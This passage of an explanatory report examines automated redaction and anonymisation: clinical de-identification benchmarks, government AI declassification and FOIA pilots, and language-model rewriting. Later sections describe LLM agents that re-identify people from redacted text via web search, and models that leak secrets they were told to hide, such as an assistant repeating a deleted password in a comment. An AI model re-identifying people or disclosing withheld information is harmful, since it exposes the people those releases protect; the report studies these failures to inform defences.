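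Contests then gave different teams the same notes. The 2006 contest had seven teams and used 889 hospital discharge summaries. The organisers replaced the real names with invented ones, many of them absent from any dictionary, and gave some patients and doctors the names of diseases. The best programs still had F-measures above 98 per cent. But the organisers later found that the winning program failed seriously on other notes from the same hospital, according to *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues, 2020).

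Ten teams entered the next contest, in 2014. Stubbs and Uzuner, who prepared its notes, report an average F-measure of 0.93 for the human annotators, scored by word. The programs averaged 0.87 and the best reached 0.96, scored by whole identifier, which is usually harder. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification Natural Language Processing* reports that the notes from a further contest, in 2016, are no longer distributed because of privacy concerns.

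The next advance was to let a program learn its own patterns. Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on notes in which people had marked the identifiers. The network processed the letters of each word and the words around it, estimated the probability of each possible label, and chose the most likely sequence of labels. It could recognise misspellings and unfamiliar phrasings without hand-written rules, but it missed "Christmas" as a date because the word never appeared in its training notes.

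Norgeot and colleagues returned to rules for their program, Philter, and accepted more false alarms to get fewer misses. They combined patterns, lists of names and lists of safe words with a statistical tool that predicts each word's part of speech.

| Detector | Notes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician, on average | Nursing notes | 98% | 81% |
| Neamatullah and colleagues' rules | The same notes, used for development | 75% | 97% |
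| Best program in the 2014 contest | 2014 contest | 99% | 96.7% |
| Dernoncourt and colleagues' network | 2014 contest | 98% | 97.4% |
| Dernoncourt and colleagues' network | Intensive-care discharge summaries | 99% | 99.3% |
| Philter | University of California, San Francisco | 78% | 99.5% |
| Philter | 2014 contest, with revised labels | 79% | 99.9% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the systems were scored against different labels. Norgeot and colleagues changed the contest's labels to follow HIPAA more closely, for example by no longer counting country names as identifiers. For the intensive-care summaries, the people who made the answer key checked only the words that an older rule-based program had flagged, so anything the program missed counted as harmless. They believed it had missed almost nothing, but the network's true recall could be lower than 99.3 per cent.

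Philter's results also show why the F-measure is a poor guide to whether text is safe to release. Philter's F-measure on the contest notes works out at about 0.88, well below the contest winner's 0.98, but it missed only about 1 sensitive word in 1,250, while the winner missed about 1 in 30.

### One miss is enough

A recall of 99 per cent sounds safe until one counts documents. Let r be the recall per identifier and n the number of identifiers in a document. If each miss is independent of the others, the detector finds all n with probability rⁿ, so the chance that the document keeps at least one is:

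> 1 − rⁿ

At 99 per cent recall, the chance of missing at least one identifier in a document that contains 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. Twenty is realistic, since the notes in the 2014 contest averaged 22.

| Recall per identifier | 5 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 100 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A detector needs a recall of about 99.95 per cent to find every identifier in 99 out of 100 documents that contain 20 identifiers each. The required recall is much lower for short texts. Neamatullah and colleagues' nursing notes had only about 0.64 identifiers each, so a program with 94 per cent recall missed an identifier in roughly 4 per cent of them. However, each patient had about 15 notes, so the program missed more than half an identifier per patient on average.

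Misses are rarely independent, because a detector that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably fail each time it appears. In a set of 1,000 documents with 20 identifiers each, a detector with 99 per cent recall misses about 200 identifiers. If those misses were independent, they would affect about 180 documents. If they came in groups of four, each group in a single document, they would affect only 50, but each of those documents would reveal much more about somebody.

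Misses have clustered this way in real tests. In Philter's test on 2,000 notes from San Francisco, all six missed words from patients' names belonged to one patient, whose six-word name appeared twice in the same note. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, tested a Dutch detector on 980 medical reports with an average of five identifiers each. It missed about 1.7 per cent of them. If the misses had been independent, about 80 reports would have kept at least one identifier, but only 50 did.

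Misses can also cluster by source. When Neamatullah and colleagues removed their program's lists of local names, its recall for places fell from 97 to 37 per cent, while its recall for patients' names hardly changed. A hospital that installed the program without those lists would leave its own name in many of its notes. An average over many hospitals would not show this, just as the overall error rate for nuclear secrets did not show the one group of Army documents that accounted for nearly half the pages.

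### Hiding missed names among invented ones

If a detector replaces every name it finds with a black box, any name it misses is easy to see. Some systems therefore replace each name they find with a realistic invented one, or surrogate, a method researchers call "hiding in plain sight". A reader who sees "Dr. Vermeer" then cannot tell whether the name is a surrogate or a leak.

Builtjes and colleagues tested how well this works by giving five Dutch-speaking readers, all clinical researchers or radiology residents, 100 reports with surrogates in place and asking them to find any original identifiers. Half of the reports still contained something the detector had missed, though often only a harmless fragment, such as one digit of a date. The researchers judged 21 leaks recognisable in principle. No reader found more than three, and together they found five. Each reader also flagged between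 24 and 55 passages that were not leaks.

The readers had to pick out 21 real identifiers among 1,039 surrogates. A reader who marked every name, date and number as real would have been right only 2 per cent of the time. The protection depends on good recall, because a detector that finds few identifiers produces few surrogates to hide the ones it misses.

The result applies only to readers who have no information beyond the text. A neighbour who knows that Mr. de Vries was in hospital in May would recognise his name among any number of surrogates, and an attacker with a staff list could check every doctor's name against it. Five readers and 21 leaks are also too few for a precise estimate. The reader who found three leaks had a detection rate of 14 per cent, with a margin of error from 3 to 36 per cent.

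Surrogates suit medical research because researchers seldom need a patient's real name. Neamatullah and colleagues' program shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which kept the intervals between them. This method would not work for the Ardell warning, because a partner government needs the real date of the disruption.

### Language models on unfamiliar text

The Dutch detector uses RoBERTa, a language model that labels the words in a text and does not write new ones. Builtjes and colleagues trained it on 3,941 reports from two hospitals, then tested it on other reports from those hospitals and from a third. They ran three other detectors on the same texts. The table gives recall for each identifier.

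| Detector | The two training hospitals | The third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| GHMSCHRFT | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| DEDUCE, a rule-based program for Dutch medical notes | 54.9% | 68.2% |
| One hospital's own rules for radiology reports | 38.6% | 29.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 33.9% | 49.8% |

OpenAI's filter is also a neural model, but its training text was general and mostly English. It found almost no hospital names or ages in the Dutch reports. A version with extra training on English medical text did no better, so the model apparently needed training on the language and conventions of Dutch hospitals. The radiology rules had high recall on the reports they were written for, but their recall fell sharply on pathology reports from the same hospital.

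GHMSCHRFT's success at the third hospital is encouraging because most earlier studies trained and tested their detectors within one institution, as *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* points out. But the third hospital supplied only radiology, pathology and emergency reports. The detector's more serious failures occurred mainly in clinical letters, which sometimes refer to patients by first name alone. Its training data contained few examples of this, and nobody has tested the detector on letters from an unfamiliar hospital.

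Builtjes and colleagues decided against using a model that generates text. Such models can detect identifiers from a written instruction, without training on marked examples, but their results depend on the wording of the instruction and the version of the model. Extra training makes them more consistent, but they may then reproduce parts of the patient notes they trained on. A detector trained on Secret reports poses the same risk, so an agency would have to protect the detector as Secret.

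### Finding advice instead of names

Government reviewers often have to find passages that have no distinctive form. Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold, among other things, the advice and opinions that officials exchange before a decision. Agencies may still have to release facts in the same document. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) therefore treats the distinction between fact and opinion as a key test of what an agency can separate and release. A suggestion that the president announce a new child-care programme would be deliberative, but an estimate of how many prisoners wrongly receive benefits would not.

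In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested whether language models could make this distinction in 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents. Of these sentences, 29 per cent were deliberative. They focused on Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, because agencies often cannot send unreviewed documents to an outside company. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and with published results for BERT, an older language model that other researchers had trained on sentences from the same collection.

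| Model and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on marked sentences | 73% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, simple question | 71% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning steps and five difficult examples | 54% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple question | 55% | 81% |

The best version of the instruction told Qwen to consider whether a decision was still open, then whether the sentence expressed an opinion, before answering. Its examples were sentences that the model had previously got wrong. This made the small model nearly as good as the commercial one, but it still missed one in five deliberative sentences, and nearly half the sentences it flagged were harmless. At that rate, if misses were independent, it would miss at least one sentence in about 99 per cent of documents containing 20 deliberative sentences. A reviewer could use the model to suggest passages, but could not rely on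 it to clear a document.

Adding a second opinion made Qwen worse. In one arrangement, where a "critic" reviewed the first answer and a "judge" settled disagreements, recall fell from 80 to 46 per cent. When the judge sided with the critic, they changed 1,087 answers from deliberative to harmless, 476 of them wrongly. A second check did help in Klisura and colleagues' database test, but it compared a query with a written list of permissions, whereas the critic only judged the same sentence again.

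Results also varied with the source of the documents. On the batch that had been hardest for earlier detectors, Qwen's recall was 75 per cent and BERT's was 57 per cent. All the documents came from the files of two officials, so performance on another department's records could be quite different.

The models may have relied on words such as "I" and "we" and verbs such as "could" and "should". Larooij and Graus found that, of the deliberative sentences Qwen identified with every version of the instruction, about 85 per cent contained a word of the first kind and 75 per cent contained one of the second. Among the harmless sentences that it always got right, the figures were 35 and 17 per cent. But advice can lack both clues, as when an official writes "the programme needs more money".

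The test was also easier than real review in one respect, because the annotators labelled each sentence as deliberative or not without considering its context. A real reviewer must also know whether the decision had already been made, and that information may be in another document.

### Why secrets are harder to find than names

Unlike a surname, an ordinary phrase in a patient's note can become sensitive because of information outside the text. Neamatullah and colleagues describe a note saying that a tornado blew away the patient's trailer the night before Christmas. The note contains no name or numerical date, but a search of news reports could reveal who the patient was. They did not design their program to find such clues.

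In the Ardell report, a detector for names and dates would mark "Ardell", "Corvanian", "3 June" and "10 June". It would miss "The source said that", and it would treat 10 June like any other date. Only six people knew the date, but that fact is not in the report, so a detector could not identify the danger, however many similar reports it was trained on.

Combinations are also hard to search for because there are so many. A report with 20 separate facts has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, any of which might identify the source. Each fact may also combine with something the reader already knows. Recall is also difficult to define. If the date and the words "port authority" identify the source only together, removing either one may be enough, but a detector that flags only one would get a lower recall score if the answer key marks both.

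Government records also have no equivalent of the marked hospital notes for programs to learn from. Two annotators who marked the same Dutch radiology reports agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But reviewers of government records can disagree about whole documents, and an agency could not publish a collection of marked secrets for outsiders to test their programs on.

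A language model has one advantage over a list of names because an operator can ask it who might have known that the strike would begin on 10 June. It could suggest union leaders and port managers from general knowledge. But to determine that only six people knew, it would need the service's own information about the people around its source, which is more sensitive than anything in the report.

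## Government trials of machine review

The State Department has the collection of marked secrets that outside researchers lack. Every year its reviewers read the classified cables (messages between Washington and its posts abroad) that are about to turn 25 and decide which ones to keep closed. In October 2022 the department began training a program on their past decisions. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the reviews, explained why in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). His staff reviewed just over 100,000 cables a year and would have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030.

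### Three outcomes for a cable

The program is a classifier that gives each whole cable a score from 0 to 1. It does not rewrite cables or mark passages in them. A score near 0 means the cable resembles those that people released, and a score near 1 means it resembles those they withheld. The program proposes release for scores below 0.10 and exemption for scores above 0.90, and a person reviews the rest (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024, *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*).

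The department trained the program on cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on more than 78,000 from 1997 that people had already reviewed. It agreed with them about 96 per cent of the time, an official says in Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing*. That figure means little by itself, because reviewers release nearly everything. The department eventually cleared 98 per cent of the 1998 cables, as far as its own information was concerned, so a program that simply released all of them would have agreed with that outcome 98 per cent of the time.

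The 1998 cables were the first the department reviewed with the program's help. Because they covered new topics and some old secrets no longer mattered, reviewers first read a sample and the data scientists retrained the program on the results. It then scored all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes. It marked 72,891 for release and 1,427 for exemption, and left 47,218 for human review. After reviewers checked some of these decisions and the department retrained the program again, the share left for human review fell from 39 to 8 per cent. By June 2024 the program had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024).

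### Two kinds of disagreement

Reviewers checked the program's decisions on the 1998 cables once before and once after the second retraining. The department had predicted how often they would agree.

| Check | Program's decision | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Release | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| First | Exempt | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Second | Release | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
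| Second | Exempt | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

In the second check, reviewers objected to about 10 of the 2,037 cables that the program would have released and about 170 of the 405 that it would have exempted. If the reviewers were right, the program would have wrongly released the first group and unnecessarily withheld the second.

The objections to proposed releases are more worrying than the wrong exemptions, although there were fewer of them. Reviewers later checked every exemption the program proposed, so they could still open a cable that it had wrongly closed, but they checked only a sample of the proposed releases. The department accepted the program's decision on 80 per cent of the cables, or about 97,000. If reviewers would have objected to those at the same rate, nearly 500 sensitive cables were cleared for release, compared with about 2,400 that the department exempted, and the whole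 process missed about one sensitive cable in six. The 99.5 per cent agreement rate is therefore clearly not a measure of recall, although ten objections are too few for a precise estimate.

Stehle and colleagues attribute the 58.1 per cent to the reviewers, who had misinterpreted the declassification guidance. They report that the problem went away once the department reinforced the policy, but give no new percentage. If they are right, the program was correct about at least some of the 170 cables, and reviewers were about to open records that the guidance protects. The 99.5 per cent would then be less reassuring too, because reviewers who read the guidance too loosely would also have been too quick to approve the program's releases.

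### Suggestions with reasons

The State Department's program gives a score but no explanation. The Defense Department has paid the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) to develop tools that show the reasons for their results. ARLIS's design uses a separate model for each exemption in a declassification guide. In a demonstration on unclassified papers about the Vietnam War, one exemption covered Agent Orange and napalm, and another covered references to neutral countries. The software highlighted the matching words, and reviewers could point at them to see which rule they had triggered.

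ARLIS argues that an agency can repair one faulty exemption model but would have to replace a single large model that made all the decisions. The laboratory would automate only the simplest exemptions, such as those a list of forbidden words can cover. For the rest, a person decides, using context that the laboratory's tools gather, such as every passage in a set of documents where two terms occur near each other. ARLIS has also proposed combining the State Department's program with the Defense Department's models. When the program's result for a cable is uncertain, the models would suggest which exemption might apply.

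The laboratory's June 2024 presentation of this work gives no accuracy figures, so its advantages are still debatable. Explanations also cover only what a model has flagged. At Ardell, such a tool might highlight "port authority" and correctly cite the rule on human sources, but fail to flag 10 June.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (September 2025), Gelbard and Hamilton of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported tests on a related task, choosing a document's classification level. They used declassified government records. Their best model, a language model called DeBERTa, recognised just over 70 per cent of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower level. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but found fewer of the Top Secret documents, which were rare in the collection.

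Scanning had garbled some of the documents' text, and leftover classification markings could reveal a document's label to a model. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that they had little training data and that the original human labels were uncertain. They suggest giving models the official classification guidelines, which human derivative classifiers already use.

### Language models that propose redactions

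In 2026 several agencies were adopting AI for the harder job of marking passages to remove from records requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is testing a system that uses language models, according to *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 30 November 2026). HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence") describes one run in which the system processed 13,089 pages in 8 hours and 4 minutes. It made 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page and five per second.

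HHS puts the error rate below 5 per cent but does not define an error. The rate could mean as many as 7,400 wrong redactions or about 650 pages containing a mistake, depending on whether HHS counted redactions or pages. The figure also does not distinguish a missed name from an unnecessary redaction.

The department also reports that "in the pages manually reviewed" the system missed no name, personal address or identifying number. The department does not say how many pages that was, and a clean result on 50 pages would be much weaker evidence than one on 5,000. The test also does not measure unnecessary redaction, so a system that blacked out every word would pass it.

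The system probably comes from a company called Anata, although the overview does not name the contractor. In September 2025 the department announced that it would hire Anata for a redaction pilot without inviting other bids. USARFP's *HHS Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Redaction Tool Pilot*, which preserves the notice, states that private organisations had used the system but nobody had successfully deployed it in similar federal settings.

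According to a privacy assessment that HHS (2026) completed in July, the language model in Anata's software recommends redactions, authorised users edit and finalise them, and the department decides what to release. The software logs the recommendations and the reviewers' actions, and the department keeps the logs for 18 months. The logs can include the exact words redacted, so an intruder who obtained them could get the secrets already separated from the harmless text.

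Other agencies are buying similar tools, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in September in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026). Customs and Border Protection is acquiring one from Google, the Interior Department uses Microsoft's, and the Justice Department uses tools from Veritone. Employees still review the recommendations. HHS reports that its Medicare agency has a separate pilot, which focuses on trade secrets and two kinds of personal information.

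The State Department's results are not a substitute for testing these tools. Its program sorted whole cables, which had a uniform format and were mostly harmless, while these tools have to find individual passages in emails, spreadsheets and case files.

### Backlogs and blame

One argument for these tools is that delay keeps harmless records closed, just as unnecessary redaction does. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that people made a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier. The Department of Homeland Security processed nearly a million that year but still ended it with 245,572 pending, about 24,500 more than at the start. The State Department's Eric Stein replied, "Should we just not release anything then and keep the status quo?" when asked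 about the risk that its program would release the wrong cables.

Supporters also expect more consistent decisions. Charlston writes that the cable program has drawn attention to human inconsistencies and errors. For example, the roughly 170 disputed exemptions led the department to discover that its reviewers were misreading the guidance. However, a program that misjudges a type of record may repeat the mistake in every office that uses it.

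Critics mostly fear that the tools will withhold too much. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that agencies already redact too much and that AI trained on their past responses will do the same. Her warning may well apply to HHS, which said in its notice that Anata had trained its technology on the department's own records. But nobody has published a count of needless redactions from any of the 2026 tools, so neither side can yet show whether the tools withhold more than human reviewers do.

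Responsibility for mistakes is also unclear. Homeland Security classes its planned redaction tool as "not high-impact", which exempts it from the stricter risk-management rules. The department already has document-review software that can "independently" mark records as relevant or irrelevant to a request, but its public AI inventory omits this capability, as Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out to FedScoop. Marshall served on a federal advisory committee whose subcommittee asked the Justice Department in 2024 for guidance on using AI in FOIA work. He writes that the Justice Department had issued none by September 2026. He wants agencies to assess the risk of each use separately; acknowledging a request, for example, would count as low risk. He also wants them to test whether each use gets more information out faster.

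### What a human approver adds

Every agency in these trials keeps people in charge of at least some decisions, and HHS promises that qualified staff will review everything its AI produces. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each of the 148,813 redactions would need about 207 hours, or more than five working weeks, to check one day's output at the pilot's speed. HHS also has fewer people to do this work because it closed the FOIA office of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and removed most FOIA staff at two other health agencies, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *FOIA Deserves Sincerity, Not More Bullshit*. Across the government, more than 600 FOIA specialists have left since the start of President Trump's second term.

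A reviewer who spent those 207 hours checking the proposed redactions could remove needless ones but would not find missed secrets, which requires reading everything the model left alone. Suppose a set of records contains 1,000 sensitive items and the model finds 950. Checking only the proposed redactions leaves the other 50 unredacted. Reading every page would reduce that to about 10 if the reviewer found 81 per cent of them, the average recall of the clinicians who searched nursing notes.

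Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. Yildirim cites two military cases from 2026. Bloomberg found that overreliance on an AI system contributed to an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed more than 150 people. CNN reported that an analyst received false information from a chatbot that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons materials, which nearly set off an operation against the ship. These cases show that people can trust a wrong answer even when lives depend on it, but not how often reviewers in a records office would do so.

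The State Department's reviewers rejected about 42 per cent of the program's proposed exemptions in the second check, so they were not simply approving its decisions. They agreed with nearly all of its proposed releases, but that result is harder to interpret. The program may have been right almost every time, or reviewers may have read more quickly once they knew it had found nothing to exempt.

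An agency could separate these explanations by having some reviewers mark the same records without seeing the program's suggestions. HHS could learn from Anata's logs how often its reviewers change a suggestion, but a low rate could mean either an accurate model or inattentive reviewers. To find out which, an agency could also delete some correct redactions from the model's proposals, pass the pages to reviewers as usual, and count how many they restore. If they restored only a few, the model would in practice be deciding what to release.

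## Rewriting and summarizing with a language model

The tools in these trials sort records or mark passages for removal. A language model can also write the release itself, as an analyst writes a tearline. It can make a fact less specific, turning "10 June" into "around 10 June", whereas a censor with a black pen can only leave the date or remove it. It can merge a strike and a closure into "disruption", which hides the cause. If the officer copied one of the port official's pet phrases into the report, a model can replace it with ordinary wording. The rewritten text also has no black boxes that a reader could measure or try to fill in.

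A model that summarises the Ardell report for partner governments might write any of these versions:

| Rewrite | What it gives away | What the partners lose |
|---|---|---|
| "According to port staff familiar with union plans, a walkout will shut the Ardell container terminal from 10 to 13 June." | The service has a human source who works at the port. The exact date narrows the suspects to six. "Walkout" reveals the cause, which the release rule may not allow. | "Probably" and "about" have gone, so a forecast reads as a fact. |
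| "Disruption is likely at the Ardell container terminal for several days from around 10 June. The credibility of the reporting is undetermined." | Somebody warned the service before the disruption began. | The cause, and a day or so of precision. |
| "Shipping in the region may face delays in June." | Almost nothing. | The port and the date, so no ship can change its plans. |

The first version is too specific and the third is too vague. The second is acceptable. If more than six people expected trouble around then, it also protects the source better than the exact date would.

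### How often summaries leak

*How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Aletras and Ma, 2025) tested six models on hospital records and refugee cases. The published documents contained no personal details, so the researchers used GPT-4o to insert invented names, dates, places and other details. They then asked the models for summaries that left these out.

Their private token ratio is the share of a document's private words that reach the summary, and their leaked documents ratio is the share of summaries that contain at least one private word. When told to omit personal details, GPT-4o repeated only 3 per cent of the private words in the hospital records, but 71 per cent of its summaries contained at least one. The table gives the leaked documents ratio for four ways of prompting.

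| Instruction | DeepSeek-Chat, hospital | DeepSeek-Chat, refugee | GPT-4o, hospital | GPT-4o, refugee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 99.6% | 86.0% | 99.9% | 88.8% |
| Summarise without personal details | 47.4% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 86.2% |
| Anonymise, then summarise | 88.1% | 42.9% | 84.2% | 70.4% |
| Summarise, then anonymise | 71.6% | 21.1% | 74.9% | 67.1% |

Hughes and colleagues recommend anonymising after summarising. This method worked best on the refugee cases, but on the hospital records both models leaked less with the simple instruction.

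They also fine-tuned four models, training them further on documents paired with anonymous summaries, and concluded that this substantially improved privacy. But the gains depended heavily on the prompt. With the simple instruction, fine-tuning cut the share of Llama 3.1 8B's refugee summaries that leaked personal details from 87.5 to 0.7 per cent, while 99 per cent of its hospital summaries still leaked them. When the prompt first had the model identify the personal details in the document, the fine-tuned model leaked them in 11 per cent of hospital summaries and 97 per cent of refugee summaries. An agency could not assume that a good result with one prompt and type of document would hold for another.

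Two doctors wrote private summaries of 74 of the hospital records for comparison. Their summaries leaked no names, dates or places, but pronouns revealed the patient's gender at a rate of 4 per cent. GPT-4o leaked gender at a rate of 8 per cent and places at 12 per cent. DeepSeek-Chat leaked gender at 16 per cent, and names, dates and places at 1 to 2 per cent. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

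The automatic scores are also open to doubt because they rely on GPT-4o to detect leaks. GPT-4o found leaks in at least 21 per cent of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries with every prompt, but human annotators found none in the 100 they read. Part of the gap may come from ages, which GPT-4o looked for but the annotators were not explicitly asked about.

### Attacking a draft until the attack fails

A text can also reveal facts indirectly, as the patient's note about the tornado does. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online comment about walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The comment names no place, but the shark was a dancer at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

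Their method uses one model to make such inferences and another to prevent them. Let t₀ be the original text.

1. The attacking model reads the current text tᵢ and tries to infer each protected attribute, such as age or location. Its successful inferences, with the clues behind them, form a set Aᵢ.
2. If Aᵢ is empty, or the process has reached its limit of rounds, it stops.
3. Otherwise the rewriting model receives tᵢ and Aᵢ and changes the passages that gave the attributes away. The result is tᵢ₊₁, which goes back to the attacker.

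The researchers tried this on comments from 426 Reddit users, with GPT-4 as both attacker and rewriter. GPT-4 could infer 86.7 per cent of the attributes from the original comments. Microsoft's commercial masking tool reduced this to 66.3 per cent. Three rounds of attack and rewriting reduced it to 45.3 per cent, and five rounds to 41.6 per cent. A rewriter given the same number of rounds but not the attacker's findings did about ten percentage points worse.

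In a study, 50 participants also found the rewritten texts much easier to read than the masked ones, scoring them 0.89 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. For preserving the meaning, they gave the rewritten texts 0.73 and the masked ones 0.47.

The loop removed precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, the attacker could identify only 1 per cent of cities but 46 per cent of countries. Some attributes also survive because the subject suggests them. GPT-4 could guess that somebody writing about lipstick was a woman even after every direct clue was gone.

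An empty Aᵢ shows only that one attacker failed. A stronger model, or a reader with background knowledge, might succeed with the same text. Xin, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that knowing someone's routine social activities could help an attacker infer that person's age or history of substance use from sanitized records.

### Attackers that search the web

Staab and colleagues' attacker had only the text, but by 2026 researchers were testing agents that could also search the web for its author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They gave it summaries of the users' posts with the links, names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 67 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the names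 it gave were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

These users had not tried to hide, so they were easier to find than most. The researchers also tested the agent on redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which 33 scientists discussed their work. The agent appeared to identify nine of the scientists, although nobody could fully verify the matches.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided that uncertainty by generating 822 interviews from public information about real people, so they knew the subject of each one. They tested defences on 143 interviews whose subject at least one attacker had already identified. Masking names and other entities lowered the attackers' average success from 75 to 62 per cent, but at least one of the 12 attackers still identified the subject in 85 per cent of the interviews. Paraphrasing the masked text lowered the average to 46 per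 cent. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34 per cent, but some attackers treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

Blocking web searches would not solve the problem either. Using only their training, three models identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the 822 people. At Ardell, a hostile service could also use sources that no web search would find, such as the port's visitor log.

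### Errors that come with new words

A language model that rewrites a text adds words of its own, which can disclose or distort information in ways that redaction, which only deletes words, cannot.

A model can restate a secret in other words. The first Ardell rewrite never uses the word "source", but "port staff familiar with union plans" describes one. When Wen and Li told their attacking models not to identify anyone, 989 answers withheld the name, but 58 per cent of those still described the person in revealing detail. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, named two institutions and mentioned a rare type of lectureship. In Holtzman and West's experiment with secret words, a model that had to conceal "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument and its bow. Claude Opus 4.6 could name the exact secret word in 14 of 30 stories it had written.

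Conspicuous omission is harder to see in a single text. When Holtzman and West told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to avoid everything associated with its secret word, it set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whether the word was "copper" or "entropy". The story whose secret word was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. Anyone who had read the whole set could pick out that story. A partner government that receives a year of warnings from the Corvanian service could make a similar comparison. If every warning based on intercepted calls mentions the cause of a disruption, a warning that leaves it out may point to a human source.

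Sometimes a model's output reveals what the model has left out. In *Nothing to See Here*, Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026) describe an assistant that deleted a password from a file and then repeated it in a comment about the deletion. They gave six models 100 writing tasks in which the user asked for an item and later withdrew it. About half of the replies mentioned the change, and a second model could recover the withdrawn item from about 13 per cent of all replies.

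A release rule usually specifies from the start what the model should omit. In a matched comparison, 36 per cent of replies mentioned the omission when the instruction was given at the start, compared with 65 per cent when the user withdrew the item later. Most of these remarks were outside the document, so software that forwards only the document would remove many of them.

Models also invent facts. Hughes and colleagues' annotators read 100 pairs of summaries, and in at least 13 pairs, one or both summaries contained personal details that were not in the source. An invented detail can do harm even though it reveals nothing true. The phrase "familiar with union plans" could lead Ardell's investigators to an innocent union official.

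Finally, a model can drop a caveat that the reader needs. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared summaries of 100 medical articles. The odds of a summary containing a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high when a model wrote it as when a human expert did. The tests used models such as GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, so the figure may be lower for current models. The first Ardell rewrite also dropped a caveat, the word "probably".

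### Who can find a paraphrased secret

A filter that checks for forbidden words would pass the first Ardell rewrite, because the rewrite doesn't contain "source", "officer", "Corvanian" or "port authority". Adding "port staff" to the list would block that sentence, but a version with "people on the quayside" would still pass. An omission leaves no word to match. A checker has to work out what a reader could conclude, so the candidates are people and other language models.

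Zhang and colleagues compared two automatic checks for statements about an edit with human labels on 375 replies. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is complete agreement, a language model scored 0.84, and a scanner that matched typical phrases and known names for the withdrawn item scored 0.63. The model reported such statements in 13.8 per cent of the documents that agents produced, but a human audit confirmed only 7.6 per cent.

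Model judges can miss small clues too. GPT-4o overlooked "he" and "she" in Hughes and colleagues' summaries, although its instructions listed pronouns as personal information. The human annotators noticed the pronouns but disagreed about whether a family's medical history counted as a leak.

Such disagreement is common. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, asked 677 people and 13 models to rate how private 250 texts were. Agreement among the people was only 0.39 on a similar scale. The larger models' ratings were close to the average human rating, but they matched individual people's ratings only about as well as those matched each other. Models also tended to rate texts as more private than people did, so a model that used these ratings to approve releases would withhold too much.

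None of this shows whether people or models are better at finding a paraphrased secret. Holtzman and West tested only models as readers. They found that the choice of reader matters. Opus matched secrets to DeepSeek's stories 87 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for DeepSeek itself. A checker weaker than the adversary's model could therefore approve a text that the adversary can decode. An agency would do well to use several strong models and a person who knows facts that no model has, such as how many people knew the date.

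### What protection costs

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured leakage and usefulness on the same texts. They used 53 of Anthropic's 1,250 published interviews, chosen because a web-searching agent had already identified the speakers. They measured usefulness by how much a reader could still recover about each speaker's background and views, taken together.

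| Method | Speakers identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other entities | 40 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 33 of 53 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 18 of 53 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 12 of 53 | 66.3% |
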